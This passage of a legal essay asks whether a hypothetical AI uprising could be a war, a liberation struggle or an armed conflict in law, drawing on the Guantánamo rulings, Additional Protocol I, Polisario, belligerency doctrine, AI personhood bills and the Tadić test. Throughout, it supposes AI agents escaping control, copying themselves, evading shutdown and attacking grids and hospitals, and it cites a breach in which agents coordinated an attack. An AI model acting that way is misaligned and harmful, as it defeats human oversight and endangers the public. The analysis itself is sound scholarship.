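Neither statement created a state of war, because bin Laden did not represent a state. The American scholar Quincy Wright had already written that a declaration of war by insurgents "would have no legal effect". *Judge Pohl* (2013), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, quotes the passage and calls its conclusion widely accepted. Under Additional Protocol I of 1977, some liberation movements can make a declaration that does have legal effect, but that is because states agreed to it by treaty.

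Bin Laden's first declaration nevertheless became important in the prosecution of the men accused of planning the attacks of 11 September 2001. They are before a US military commission at Guantánamo Bay, which can try them only for conduct connected with hostilities. If the conflict began after the attacks, the commission could not try anyone for helping the hijackers beforehand, though that help was still a crime. Mustafa al-Hawsawi, whom prosecutors accuse of helping hijackers with money and travel, made this argument. The Miami Herald reported that lawyers for another defendant, Ammar al Baluchi, said the conflict began on 7 October 2001, when US forces invaded Afghanistan.

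Prosecutors dated the start of hostilities to the 1996 declaration. Their fallback, according to Just Security's *Getting It Wrong*, was 20 August 1998, when the United States briefly bombarded supposed al-Qaeda targets. The article calls the prosecution's position implausible, which is understandable, since the first date rests on a text and the second on a single bombardment.

The judge, Colonel James Pohl, adopted neither date. The commission had ordered an evidentiary hearing on the matter in May 2017 (Military Commissions Trial Judiciary, 2018). In April 2018, Pohl ruled that hostilities already existed on the day of the attacks and for some time before it. Fox News' *US already fighting Al Qaeda before 9/11, military judge rules* reported that he thought it "unnecessary to decide a date certain" for when they began.

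Pohl's reasoning relied much more on American institutions than on bin Laden. Congress had written the commissions' statute to cover offences "on, before or after September 11, 2001", and Lawfare reports that Pohl treated the meaning of that phrase as plain. A defence filing published by the Office of Military Commissions quotes his view that the commission owed "great deference" to Congress and the president on whether and when an armed conflict exists. Just Security reports that later rulings went further and held that the start of hostilities was a political question the commission could not decide. The article objects that, to convict, the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that an armed conflict existed.

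In an earlier ruling, which Opinio Juris criticises, Pohl had given more weight to the idea that a group like al-Qaeda can declare war. His only authority for it was an 1832 line about conflicts between states by the Prussian military theorist Carl von Clausewitz. Prosecutors have used a private declaration as evidence of intent and of a starting date, but the 2018 ruling did not depend on it. The declaration looked important in hindsight because of the attacks that followed.

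### What a Stage 1 manifesto would change

Suppose the AI agents at Stage 1 demand freedom and say they are at war with humanity until they get it. Their statement isn't a declaration of war, because no state issued it, and nobody holds a constitutional office with the power to issue one on their behalf. The statement would not make other countries neutral or give soldiers a right to attack anyone.

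A head of state can say publicly that the country is at war without legally declaring war. In 1965 the president of Pakistan said in a broadcast that his country was at war with India. An arbitrator later held that this was not a declaration, because Pakistan had not addressed it to India. In 1958 a US court treated a speech by President Nasser of Egypt as a declaration of war on Britain and France, partly because a later official statement confirmed that he had meant it that way. Dinstein disagrees with the court because people misunderstood the speech at the time, and he argues that a declaration that leaves its audience unsure has no value.

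The agents' demand might also resemble an ultimatum. Dinstein distinguishes two kinds: a threat to start fighting if the other side refuses, and a warning that war will begin automatically at a set deadline. Even when a state sends the ultimatum, only the second kind satisfies Hague Convention III. A demand to "free us" with no deadline would be neither.

The manifesto would still have practical consequences. Investigators could treat it as evidence that the agents share a purpose, and operators of power stations and hospitals would have reason to prepare. Prosecutors might charge any person who wrote it or helped publish it with making threats. If Stage 3 followed, lawyers might use the manifesto to date the start of the conflict, as the Guantánamo prosecutors did.

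Stage 1 would be a poor choice of date for the start of the conflict, because there has been no violence by then. The International Law Association (2010), a body of international lawyers, found that violence must be organised and intense before peacetime rules give way. Backdating the conflict could also expose someone who helped the agents at Stage 1 to a war crimes charge for something done in peacetime.

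### Who wrote it, and did they mean it?

All of this assumes that AI agents wrote the manifesto. The law has no established test for authenticating such a text, so investigators would have to adapt ordinary digital forensics.

Proof that a machine wrote the manifesto would settle very little, because anyone can ask a chatbot to write one in the voice of an oppressed AI. Investigators would need to know who or what decided to publish it. They would trace the account that posted the text to a server, look for a model running there, and recover the model's instructions and stored notes. Finding a human request for a manifesto would settle the question, but not finding one wouldn't rule out a person, who could have deleted the request or planted the behaviour earlier through a backdoor.

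Investigators may also be unable to get the best evidence, which is the agents' messages to one another and their reasoning. METR was able to study both after the breach of Hugging Face. But at Stage 1 the agents might be running on rented or hijacked machines, and the developer's records might stop at the moment of escape. Investigators might then depend on hosting companies for evidence, some of them abroad.

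The senders could offer evidence that they are an AI, but the most obvious kinds would not settle the question. A digital signature can show that two messages came from the holder of the same secret key, but not whether the holder is a machine. Secret files from the developer would show access, which a human thief might also have. Even a correct prediction of the next power cut would show only that the senders controlled the attack or knew about it.

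It is harder still to tell whether the agents meant what they wrote. Language models learn from human writing, which includes many stories about machines that revolt, so a model can produce a convincing demand for freedom without any plan to pursue it. The agents' conduct is better evidence than their wording. Agents that copied themselves to new servers, evaded shutdown and coordinated around the demand would be acting as if they meant it, whatever was happening inside them, unlike agents that posted the manifesto and went back to summarising medical statistics. Investigators could also run fresh copies of the same model under similar conditions to see whether the demand reappeared without prompting, although agents' behaviour can vary from one run to the next.

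A manifesto in the name of "the AIs" might represent only the agent that wrote it. In the Hugging Face incident, hundreds of the agents took no part in the attack. A government that answered such a manifesto might find nobody able to make or keep a promise on behalf of the others.

### Declaring war on AI systems

A government's declaration of war on an AI would at least be easy to authenticate, because a legislature votes in public. The wording of the US Constitution doesn't rule out Congress declaring war on the AI systems responsible for the deaths at Stage 2. But in the *Prize Cases* Justice Grier said Congress had the power to declare "a national or foreign war", and he held that it could not use that power against an American state. That suggests the target should be a foreign country, though the Court was not considering anything like software.

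Judges might well avoid the question, as the Guantánamo commission did with the start of hostilities. The declaration could then have legal effects at home, because some statutes give a government extra powers in a declared war. Whether those statutes applied would depend on their wording, and a law about war with a foreign nation would be hard to extend to a set of programs.

Congress could authorise force instead of declaring war, as it did after al-Qaeda's attacks in 2001. That law allowed the president to use force against the "nations, organizations, or persons" responsible, and it also met the War Powers Resolution's requirement for congressional approval. A similar law could name AI systems and limit where and when force could be used, without anyone having to decide whether a program can be an enemy.

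Under international law, a declaration of war on AI systems would be a political statement. Common Article 2 of the Geneva Conventions requires states on both sides of an international armed conflict. The ICRC extends this to other bodies with international legal personality, such as the United Nations, and makes a narrow exception for wars of national liberation. AI systems have no such personality, so the declaration could not start an international armed conflict. Whether a non-international armed conflict existed would still depend on the fighting.

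A declaration would also give the United States no right to use force abroad. At Stage 4, other governments could interpret a resolution promising to destroy the systems "wherever they are" as a threat to bomb data centres in the second country. The UN Charter prohibits threatening another state with force as well as using it, so a government could breach the Charter by making a declaration that had no effect on the machines.

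## Would a claim to be fighting for liberation change the law?

A claim to be fighting for liberation can change a conflict's legal status only if it is made on behalf of a people, and AI systems are not a people. Under a 1977 treaty, a movement that represents a people fighting colonial rule, foreign occupation or a racist regime can bring its struggle under the rules for wars between states. An older practice let governments recognise strong rebels as a party to a war. It has almost died out, but a foreign government could still try to revive it for an AI movement. How sincerely the rebels want freedom doesn't matter under either rule.

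### The treaty route

International law once classed wars of national liberation as civil wars, according to the ICRC. That changed with the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, a 1977 treaty usually called Additional Protocol I. Article 1(4) extends the rules on international armed conflict to the struggles of "peoples" against colonial powers, alien occupiers and "racist regimes". The people must be exercising their right of self-determination, which is the right to choose their own political status, for example by becoming independent.

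Under Article 96(3), the authority that represents the people sends a declaration to Switzerland, the depositary that keeps the treaty's official documents, committing itself to apply the Geneva Conventions and the Protocol. Once Switzerland receives the declaration, those treaties bind both sides equally. The movement takes on a state's duties in war and gains a state's rights, including its fighters' immunity from prosecution for lawful acts of war. It does not become a state, because under Article 4 applying the treaties does not change the parties' legal status.

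The drafters had particular struggles in mind, such as those against Portugal's African empire and apartheid South Africa. The rule had no practical use for decades, because Portugal's African colonies were independent before the Protocol opened for signature and South Africa did not join until apartheid had ended.

### The Polisario Front's declaration

The Polisario Front was the first movement to use the rule successfully. It seeks independence for Western Sahara, a former Spanish colony, most of which Morocco controls. On 23 June 2015 it deposited a one-sentence declaration as the authority representing the people of Western Sahara. Three days later, the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Notification to the Governments of the States parties to the Geneva Conventions* (2015) announced that the declaration had taken effect on the day of deposit. Geneva Call's *Geneva Conventions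 and armed movements* described the move as unprecedented.

The notification gave no reasons, but a researcher obtained the internal Swiss memorandum through a freedom of information request and described it in *Wars of national liberation* (Oxford University Press, 2018). Swiss officials had found that the people of Western Sahara had a right to self-determination, that the Polisario Front represented them, and that Morocco was acting as an "alien occupying power". Morocco had also ratified the Protocol in 2011. The officials concluded that they had to accept the declaration.

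They had accepted none of the earlier declarations. The African National Congress sent one in 1980, the Palestine Liberation Organization in 1989 and the National Democratic Front of the Philippines in 1996. None of the governments these groups were fighting had joined the Protocol at the time.

Morocco protested within a week, in a letter that the Swiss Federal Council (2015) circulated to the other parties. The Moroccan government expressed astonishment at the "so-called declaration" and accused Switzerland of disregarding its responsibilities as depositary. The declaration had little practical effect, because the two sides had been observing a ceasefire since 1991 and did not resume fighting until 2020.

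### Where an AI movement would fail

If the AI agents emailed the Swiss government a copy of the Polisario declaration at Stage 3, with the names changed, officials would have several reasons to reject the declaration, even if the violence amounted to an armed conflict.

One possible reason is that the opposing state has not joined the Protocol, in which case the declaration has no effect. *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*, an online encyclopaedia article, lists 175 parties as of June 2025, but the United States signed in 1977 and never ratified. President Reagan declined to send the treaty to the Senate in 1987, partly because he objected to special treatment for wars of national liberation. If the campaign took place in the United States, officials could therefore reject the declaration without considering what an AI system is. Officials in Australia or France, which are both parties,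 would need another reason to reject it.

The word "peoples" rules out AI systems in every country. The Protocol doesn't define the word, and lawyers have long disagreed about which human groups qualify. In a 1990 report, experts convened by UNESCO listed features such as a common history, language and territory, but they started from "a group of individual human beings". The word's ordinary meaning is also limited to humans. AI agents that run on one model share an origin and may share a goal, but that doesn't make them a people.

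An advocate for the systems could point out that old rules sometimes apply to cases their drafters never imagined. Oxford University Press draws that lesson from the Polisario declaration. But Western Sahara was a fairly conventional case, in which the population of a former colony opposed a neighbouring state that had moved in. Extending the rule to software would take a new agreement between states. Article 97 allows any party to propose an amendment, but probably none would propose one to benefit rebellious AI systems.

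The systems would also have the wrong kind of opponent, because their complaint would be against the companies that own and control them. They would have no territory for a foreign power to occupy, and "racist regimes" meant governments like South Africa's under apartheid. Some states interpret self-determination just as narrowly. India declared in 1979 that the right applies only to peoples under foreign domination.

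The body that signs the declaration must also represent a people. The UN General Assembly had described the Polisario Front as the representative of the people of Western Sahara long before 2015. The agents that wrote the declaration might represent only themselves, as with the Stage 1 manifesto. Britain gave itself a veto in practice when it ratified the Protocol in 1998. It said it would not consider itself bound by a declaration in a conflict of its own unless it had expressly recognised that the body making it genuinely represented a people.

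Finally, the declaration is a promise to obey the rules. For the AI systems, that would include not attacking hospitals, preventing and punishing violations within their own ranks, and paying compensation where the case demanded it. Because the systems cannot own anything, it is hard to see how they would pay that compensation.

The human supporters who join at Stage 4 would not solve the problem, because people who share a political cause are not a people in the legal sense, any more than the members of a party are. The result might differ if a genuine liberation movement, with its own territory and population, fought alongside the AI systems. Its declaration could be valid, but it would be on behalf of that human population.

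### Recognising rebels as belligerents

Before these treaties existed, a government could recognise rebels as belligerents, which meant accepting that they were fighting a real war and had the rights of a party to it. Recognition did not imply that the rebels had a state or a just cause. In 1947 the jurist Hersch Lauterpacht listed the usual conditions. The fighting had to be general, not local. The rebels had to hold and administer a substantial part of the country and obey the laws of war under a responsible authority. Foreign states also needed a practical reason to take a position, such as a blockade that affected their shipping.

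If a government recognised its own rebels, the full law of war applied between them. A foreign government that recognised them became neutral, so it had to treat both sides alike and let both search its merchant ships for military supplies. Britain took this step in May 1861, a few weeks after Lincoln announced the blockade that the Supreme Court later upheld in the *Prize Cases*. The United States protested, although the blockade had given Britain good grounds for doing so.

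Governments came to dislike the doctrine because recognition gave rebels prestige. In the Spanish Civil War of 1936–39, General Franco's side held much of the country and had a regular army, but Britain and France never granted it belligerent rights. The Geneva Conventions of 1949 then removed much of the humanitarian need for recognition, because the minimum standards that Common Article 3 sets for civil wars apply whether or not anyone has recognised the rebels. The ICRC (2016) still describes the article as the core treaty provision for such conflicts. In 2008, President Hugo Chávez of Venezuela urged other governments to recognise Colombia's FARC guerrillas as belligerents, but Colombia objected and the idea won little support.

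Nobody has formally abolished the doctrine, however. An AI movement at Stage 3 might satisfy the condition of widespread fighting, but it would not govern any territory, since running on servers in a region does not amount to administering it. It is also doubtful that the systems would have a "responsible authority", by which Lauterpacht meant people whom others could hold to account.

A hostile government might recognise the movement anyway, perhaps to embarrass the country under attack, though this is speculation. Lawyers generally regard premature recognition of human rebels as unlawful interference in another state's affairs. If the same rules applied, recognition would bind only the government that granted it, so the country under attack could go on treating the systems as dangerous property and their supporters as criminals.

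Recognition would also restrict the government that granted it. As a neutral, it could not arm the AI systems or let them use its territory as a base. In 1872, for example, an arbitration tribunal ordered Britain to pay the United States $15.5 million for not doing enough to stop Confederate warships, most famously the *Alabama*, from leaving British ports. If the second country at Stage 4 recognised the systems as belligerents and continued to host them, it would breach its duties as a neutral.

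### Could AI systems become legal persons?

A legislature could give AI systems legal personality, as legislatures have done for companies, but most recent American legislation rules it out. Idaho banned AI personhood in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, and Tennessee has since done the same, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026). The article counts similar bills in 12 states since 2022. AI was almost incidental to Idaho's law, which predates ChatGPT and also covers animals, inanimate objects and features of the environment.

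Newer bills are about AI itself. Tennessee's excludes AI systems from the legal definitions of "human being", "life" and "natural person", and it passed the Senate by 26 to 6 and the House by 93 to 2, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). Oklahoma's House approved another by 94 to 2, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). The Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1769* would try to settle a scientific question by declaring every AI system "non-sentient" for all purposes of state law. LEX 18's *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility* reports that a state representative wants a law in 2027 to stop criminals from blaming an AI system for what they did with it.

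These laws change little for now, since AI systems had no rights to lose. As AI Frontiers points out, they mainly stop judges from granting AI systems personhood. They do not affect whether an armed conflict exists, which is a question of international law.

Delaware, the leading American state for incorporating companies, is considering a bill that comes closer to granting legal personality. It would create the "Artificial Intelligence Company", which an AI agent could run without directors or employees. The company could own property, make contracts and sue in its own name. Its sole member, similar to a shareholder, would be a human or another company and would have to give it enough capital. Beyond that, the member would be liable for the company's debts only in cases such as fraud or wilful lawbreaking. According to Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), the scheme would begin with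 a 30-month trial under a committee of state officials. The bill awaits the legislature's return in January 2027.

The company would have legal personality, not the AI agent that runs it, though the agent would get much of the practical benefit. In a Fortune (2026) commentary, Delaware's secretary of state and the chief executive of Norm Ai, a firm working with the state on the plan, argued that a legal identity would create "a defined target" for responsibility and damages. But Christopher Bruner, a professor of business law, told WHYY that there was no overall plan for dealing with the harm such companies could cause (*'Not putting brakes on'*). James Comer, who chairs the House Oversight Committee in Congress, warned that the scheme could protect AI companies and their investors from responsibility (TechRadar, *This US state wants to let AI set up and run an entire business*).

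An economic argument supports the critics on one point. In a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank observes that many AI entities may run on the same underlying model, so a single defect could make all of them cause harm at once. Ordinary risk-pooling fails in that situation, and a liberation campaign would look the same to an insurer. Zucca concludes that the developer's incentives matter most, yet current liability rules make developers bear only a small fraction of the harm.

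Scholars disagree about whether legal personhood would make AI systems safer. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that advanced systems should have the right to own property and make contracts, partly to make them legally accountable and partly to reduce the risk of conflict. A system with assets has something to lose, and a court could fine it or cut off its computing power. AI Frontiers considers the argument worth testing but acknowledges that a rogue AI agent might use the same rights to gain wealth and power.

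Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, reject both usual grounds for AI personhood. They argue that "natural" personhood, which belongs to beings that deserve rights in themselves, requires a lasting, unified consciousness that current AI systems probably lack. "Juristic" personhood, the kind companies have, is a practical device. They think granting even this to AI would lead step by step to humans losing power, so they want natural persons to keep control of every AI system.

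Whichever side is right, legal personality would not bring an AI under the treaty, because being a legal person is separate from having a right of self-determination. A company is a legal person but has no such right, while the people of Western Sahara have the right even though they are not a legal person under Moroccan law.

### Rebels whom the law treated as property

Governments have previously fought rebels who were legally property. Rome fought three large wars against slaves, two in Sicily and a third, from 73 to 71 BC, against the gladiator Spartacus and his army. In the first Sicilian revolt, the rebel leader Eunus took the title of king and issued coins. Roman writers called these conflicts wars, and Rome sent consuls and legions to fight them, but it did not treat the rebels as lawful enemies. Crassus, who defeated Spartacus, had some 6,000 prisoners crucified along the Appian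 Way. He received an ovation, a lesser honour than a triumph, because Romans considered slaves unworthy opponents. The historian Florus thought any war against slaves was a disgrace, and wrote that he did not know what to call the one Spartacus led. So a government can call a revolt a war, and fight it as one, while denying the rebels all the rights of a lawful enemy.

In 1839, Africans whom slave traders had recently taken to Cuba seized the Spanish schooner *Amistad*, killed the captain and tried to sail home. The US Navy found the ship off Long Island. Spain demanded the captives back under a treaty on "ships and merchandise" rescued from pirates or robbers, and the American government supported the demand. In 1841 the US Supreme Court refused. Justice Joseph Story held that the captives had never lawfully been slaves, because Spain had banned the African slave trade. They were kidnapped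 free people, he reasoned, and though the killings were dreadful, using force to regain their liberty did not make them pirates or robbers. But he saw no reason why the treaty's word "merchandise" should not cover them if Spanish law had made them slaves.

The *Creole* case, later the same year, involved that harder situation. The ship was carrying about 135 people from Virginia to be sold in New Orleans, and American law did treat them as slaves. Nineteen of them took control of the ship, killing a slave trader, and directed it to Nassau in the Bahamas, where Britain had abolished slavery. The US government called them mutineers and murderers and wanted them back. British officials let the others go free and detained the nineteen, whom a local court released in 1842. The Louisiana Supreme Court decided in *McCargo v. New Orleans Insurance Company* (1845) that the insurers did not have to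 pay for the lost "property", because the policy excluded insurrection. A decade later, an Anglo-American commission awarded the owners $110,330 from Britain, reasoning that slavery was not yet contrary to international law.

Four authorities therefore variously treated the same revolt as a crime, an escape to freedom, an excluded insurance risk and a loss of property. None called it a war. The classification depended on which country's law applied and whether the rebels were already free under that law.

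A lawyer for AI systems might find these arguments useful, but the analogy fails on the most important point. The rebels in Italy and on the two ships were human beings, and the law wrongly denied them personhood. Even Florus, who despised slaves, conceded that they were a kind of human being. But the moral status of AI systems is disputed. Some researchers, including Jeff Sebo and Robert Long, believe AI systems might be conscious or become so. Hoel and Aguirre doubt it, and add that even a conscious version of today's systems would lack the unified consciousness that personhood requires. Anthropic has called its own model's moral status "deeply uncertain", according to The Regulatory Review. An AI system's demand for freedom is poor evidence either way, because a model can imitate the speeches and memoirs of people who escaped slavery.

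Judges would also lack the legal basis that Story had, because no country has a law under which AI systems are already free. Story could free the *Amistad* captives without challenging slavery itself because they had never been slaves under Spanish law.

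## When would violence by AI systems count as an armed conflict?

Whether the campaign was a war in law would depend on the fighting itself, not on a declaration of war or a claim to liberation. Violence inside a country becomes a non-international armed conflict when it is intense enough and the group behind it is organised enough. Months of drone attacks could well be intense enough. It is less clear whether a group of AI systems with no human members can be an "organised armed group". No court has ruled on that, and no state appears to have taken a position.

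### The test from the Tadić case

Lawyers still use the definition of armed conflict that appeals judges at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) wrote in October 1995. The case was against Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb accused of atrocities against Muslims and Croats, who was the first person the tribunal tried. His lawyers argued that the tribunal had no jurisdiction, partly because there had been no armed conflict at the place and time of the alleged crimes. The judges disagreed, and held that an armed conflict exists when states use armed force against each other, or when there is "protracted armed violence between governmental authorities and organized armed groups" or between such groups. *Armed conflict*, a page of case law published by the tribunal's successor, the IRMCT, quotes the definition.

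Almost any use of armed force between states counts as an armed conflict. Within a country, judges look for intense violence and organised parties, which separate armed conflicts from riots, banditry and isolated acts of terrorism. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Threshold of Non-International Armed Conflict* (Radin and Coats, 2016) reports that lawyers now consider this test part of customary international law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a particular treaty.

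Once a conflict exists, the law of armed conflict also applies in places where nobody is fighting. At Stage 3, the law could cover a data centre hundreds of kilometres from the nearest attack. The Tadić judges said the law continues to apply until there is "a peaceful settlement", which would be hard to reach if nobody could negotiate on behalf of the AI systems. Many lawyers accept that a conflict can also end when the fighting stops for good.

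### How much violence is enough?

The ICTY never set a minimum number of deaths or days. In the trial of Ramush Haradinaj, a commander in the Kosovo Liberation Army (KLA), the ICTY (2008) listed the signs of intensity that judges had relied on:

- the number, duration and intensity of individual clashes
- the weapons and other military equipment used, and how much ammunition the sides fired
- how many people fought, and in what kinds of forces
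- casualties, destruction and the number of civilians who fled.

None of these factors is essential. The judges added that courts had interpreted "protracted" to refer more to the violence's intensity than its duration. Three months later, in the ICTY's *The Prosecutor v. Ljube Boškoski and Johan Tarčulovski* (2008), a different panel cautioned against overlooking duration. Its list of factors also included the spread of clashes over territory, the mobilisation of troops, sieges, road closures and ceasefires.

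Past cases give a better idea of the threshold. In Kosovo, clashes at three family compounds in February and March 1998 were "particularly violent yet isolated", with calmer periods between them. According to the ICTY's summary of the Haradinaj judgment, the conflict became intense enough to meet the threshold on 22 April. By then there was frequent shelling, civilians were fleeing the countryside and the Yugoslav army had deployed on a large scale.

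A campaign can count as an armed conflict without killing thousands of people. The Boškoski case concerned an ethnic Albanian rebellion in Macedonia in 2001. By the highest estimates, 168 people died that year, and the judges acknowledged that this was a low number. They still found that there was an armed conflict, largely because at least 134,000 people had left their homes and the government had sent in tanks, combat helicopters and its reserves.

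The shortest example is from Argentina, where armed militants attacked an army barracks in 1989 and fought soldiers for about thirty hours. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights called the fighting an armed conflict. The International Law Association found no smaller engagement that a court, state, international organisation or scholar had described that way.

The judges in the Boškoski case ruled that terrorist acts can count towards intensity, rejecting the defendants' argument that they never should. An isolated attack isn't enough, but a sustained series can be, especially if the state needs its army to respond. Attacks by AI systems on hospitals would therefore count, even though such attacks are illegal in any armed conflict.

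The government's response also counts, which makes the test slightly circular. As Radin and Coats explain, judges add up the violence on both sides. A government that sent bombers against a small group of machines would make the situation look more like an armed conflict than one that sent technicians. A minister's label for the situation doesn't decide the matter, but what the state does under that label can be evidence. In the Macedonia case, the judges gave some weight to prosecutions for offences that could be committed only during an armed conflict.

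### How organised must the group be?

The Boškoski judges sorted the signs of organisation into five groups:

- **Command:** leaders who give orders, a headquarters, a spokesperson and internal rules.
- **Operations:** the ability to plan a common strategy, coordinate units and perhaps control territory.
- **Logistics:** recruits, training, weapons, uniforms and communications.
- **Discipline:** rules and training that allow the group to apply the basic law of armed conflict.
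- **A single voice:** the ability to negotiate for its members and make agreements such as ceasefires.

Again, no single factor is essential, and the rebel forces in these cases were often makeshift. The KLA's general staff had no fixed location and did not meet regularly, and earlier judges had found that uniforms had "little bearing" on how the group functioned. In Macedonia, the National Liberation Army had some 2,000 to 2,500 fighters and moved supplies on foot, by tractor and by donkey. The judges had no direct evidence that it had distributed its written rules to all its units, but they were persuaded by what it achieved, which included forcing the government to commit its whole army, agreeing to ceasefires and later disarming under an agreement with NATO.

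For a group's violence to count as an armed conflict, its leaders must at least have enough control over members for the group to be able to obey the basic rules in Common Article 3 of the Geneva Conventions. A Belgian military court refused to classify the situation in Somalia in 1993 as an armed conflict because the groups there were anarchic and had no responsible command. Frequent violations of the rules do not prove that a group is unable to obey them, and the Boškoski judges pointed out that some terrorist attacks need careful planning and a coordinated command.

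Additional Protocol II, a 1977 treaty on civil wars, is stricter. The group must have a responsible command and must control enough territory to carry out "sustained and concerted military operations" and implement the treaty. It must also be fighting the government, because the treaty does not cover conflicts between armed groups. AI systems that ran on scattered servers would fail the territorial test, even if they were well organised. The United States has also not ratified the treaty. The relevant standard for a liberation campaign would almost certainly be the lower one in Common Article 3.

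### Can a group with no human members qualify?

The Tadić definition does not explicitly require the members of an armed group to be human. The judges had no reason to specify this, since every armed group they had encountered consisted of people. Arguments for and against counting AI systems as an armed group therefore rely on analogy.

#### The functional case

The indicators mostly describe what a group can do. The Haradinaj judges said the parties must be organised enough "to confront each other with military means", which AI agents might manage. One agent could assign tasks to others, check their work and cut off any that disobeyed. The agents could obtain computing power and drones instead of recruits and rifles, issue statements and perhaps keep to a ceasefire. In the Hugging Face breach, hundreds of agents coordinated an attack on another company's computers.

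A group also does not need the structure of a regular army. *Decentralized armed groups*, an article in a Red Cross journal, examines whether loosely connected human groups can be parties to a conflict. A set of AI systems might have a tighter chain of command than some of these groups. Some scholars also question whether other categories in this law apply only to people. Grimal and Pollard (2020), for example, question whether the concept of a "civilian" should be limited to humans.

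Supporters of the functional case can also appeal to the law's purpose. Civilians near a drone battle need protection, whoever or whatever controls the drones. If no armed conflict exists, even a government soldier who deliberately shoots a prisoner cannot be guilty of a war crime.

That argument is weaker than it looks, because murder is still a crime in peacetime and human rights law still binds the government. Radin and Coats note that human rights law is often seen as protecting people more in peacetime than the law of armed conflict does in war. Recognising an armed conflict with machines could therefore leave the people around them less protected.

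#### The case against

The main objection to treating an AI system as a party to a conflict is that a party must be able to bear legal duties. Under Common Article 3, "each Party to the conflict shall be bound" to apply its rules, and an AI system cannot be legally bound. A rebel group is not a legal person in domestic law either, but courts can punish its human members. A common explanation of why rebels must obey the Geneva Conventions is that their state accepted the treaties for everyone under its authority, which would be hard to extend to software.

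Lewis (2022), in *On 'Responsible AI' in War*, argues that international law presupposes that human beings carry it out. Lewis makes this argument about states, international organisations and the International Criminal Court, so applying it to armed groups is an inference. The inference seems reasonable because armed groups also act and answer for their conduct through people.

Governments appear to be moving towards the same view. According to the Lieber Institute, the May 2025 draft of a possible agreement on autonomous weapons, which governments are still negotiating, says that the law of armed conflict imposes obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, but not on machines. The text is not final, concerns weapons that someone has chosen to use, and does not settle what counts as a "party". The ICRC blog post *Will AI fundamentally alter how wars are initiated, fought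 and concluded* (2024) describes armed conflict as "intrinsically" human, but that is an observation about war so far, not a legal rule.

Behaving in line with a rule is different from being bound by it. If a missile is programmed to avoid hospitals, the duty under the Geneva Conventions belongs to the people who programmed and launched it. A defender of the functional case could argue that a model might follow the rules more reliably than frightened teenage fighters, and engineers could test whether it refused to attack a hospital. But passing that test wouldn't show that the model itself had a legal duty.

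#### What research on autonomous weapons adds

Radin and Coats consider a related problem, in which human rebels rely heavily on weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves. They see three reasons for requiring an armed group to be organised. The requirement rules out private violence by individuals, reflects the old assumption that only a coordinated group could cause large-scale violence and, most importantly, ensures that the group can apply the law.

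They argue that autonomous weapons would simplify a rebel group's structure, since machines don't need barracks or pay, but that this alone would not disqualify the group as a party to an armed conflict. The case is harder if the group shrinks to, say, five people whose machines can fight like an army. Those five might be able to obey the law and cause enough violence to qualify, but the drafters of the Geneva Conventions probably would not have considered them a party to a war. If they did qualify, the requirement that a group be organised would mean very little.

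The rebels' control over their weapons matters even more. If a group uses weapons that it can't adjust after launch, and does so throughout its operations, it may lose the ability to apply the law and could then fail the organisation test. In an AI liberation campaign, no human would control the weapons at all. Radin and Coats do not discuss a group with no human members, but their reasoning makes it harder to argue that such a group would pass the test.

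Radin and Coats also ask whether the destruction of machines should count as much as human deaths in judging intensity. If it did, two fleets of cheap drones could start an armed conflict by destroying each other. They worry that this would trigger rules that allow people to be killed for belonging to an armed group. An AI side with no human members would have nobody who could be killed for membership, so the danger would be to bystanders.

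#### Counting only the human supporters

A middle position is that AI systems are always equipment and only people can form an armed group. On this view, there would be no armed group at Stages 1 to 3, and so no armed conflict, however bad the violence. At Stage 4, lawyers would ask whether the human supporters were organised enough to count as an armed group.

This fits existing law best. Oddly, though, months of attacks by machines alone would not count as an armed conflict, but they could become one if a few hundred poorly armed people joined in.

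It would also be difficult to attribute the machines' violence to the supporters. Saito and Godsoe (2026), in *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law*, examine a similar problem, in which a single civilian launches a team of autonomous hacking agents. Under Red Cross guidance, a civilian takes a direct part in hostilities only if the harm follows from their act in one causal step. They argue that this standard fails here because the agents decide what to do after they are launched. If the person who launched the agents is hard to connect to the damage, supporters who joined months later would be even harder to connect. It would be much easier to connect supporters who chose the targets.

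Under present law, the argument against treating a group made up only of AI systems as an armed group seems stronger. Every version of the organisation test requires a group to be able to apply the laws of war, and so far only people have been answerable under those laws. The functional argument is more persuasive as a proposal for changing the rules. But the law is unsettled enough that a government's lawyers could defend either answer, particularly after a deadly attack.

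### Can hacking alone start an armed conflict?

Software might be the only weapon used in Stage 2. The standard reference on how the law applies to such cases is the *Tallinn Manual*, which nineteen international law experts wrote with support from CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre. The manual is influential, but it isn't a treaty. The second edition came out in 2017, and work on the third was still "ongoing" in 2026, according to Just Security's biography of one of its editors, *Marko Milanovic*.

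The second edition accepts that cyber operations alone can amount to a non-international armed conflict, but only in exceptional cases. The violence must be comparable to that of an ordinary conflict. Breaking into networks and stealing or deleting data is not enough, even on a large scale.

The ICRC took a similar view in its 2016 commentary on the First Geneva Convention. It said that hacking could be intense enough to count as armed conflict if it opened the floodgates of a dam or made trains or aircraft collide, but probably not if it only blocked internet services or destroyed data. Germany said much the same in its 2021 position on cyberspace. France's armed forces ministry said in 2019 that it could not rule out a purely digital armed conflict in principle, but that this depended on whether cyber operations could cause enough violence.

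A power cut falls between these examples. Turning off the lights for an evening would not be enough to count as an armed conflict. If the same operation stopped ventilators and killed patients, the deaths would count as effects of the attack, but a single blackout could still be too isolated to qualify. No state is known to have recognised an armed conflict based on hacking alone, so the threshold is largely theoretical even for human hackers.

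The Tallinn experts also discussed groups that exist only online. Members need not meet in person to be organised, but they must cooperate. Hackers who attack the same target separately because they share a grievance are not an organised armed group. This could determine whether AI systems count as one, since copies of one model might do the same thing at the same time without communicating. Investigators would need to find messages, shared plans or a division of tasks before they could conclude that the copies had coordinated.

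### The four stages

At Stage 1 there is no armed conflict on any view, because there is no violence, however well organised the agents are.

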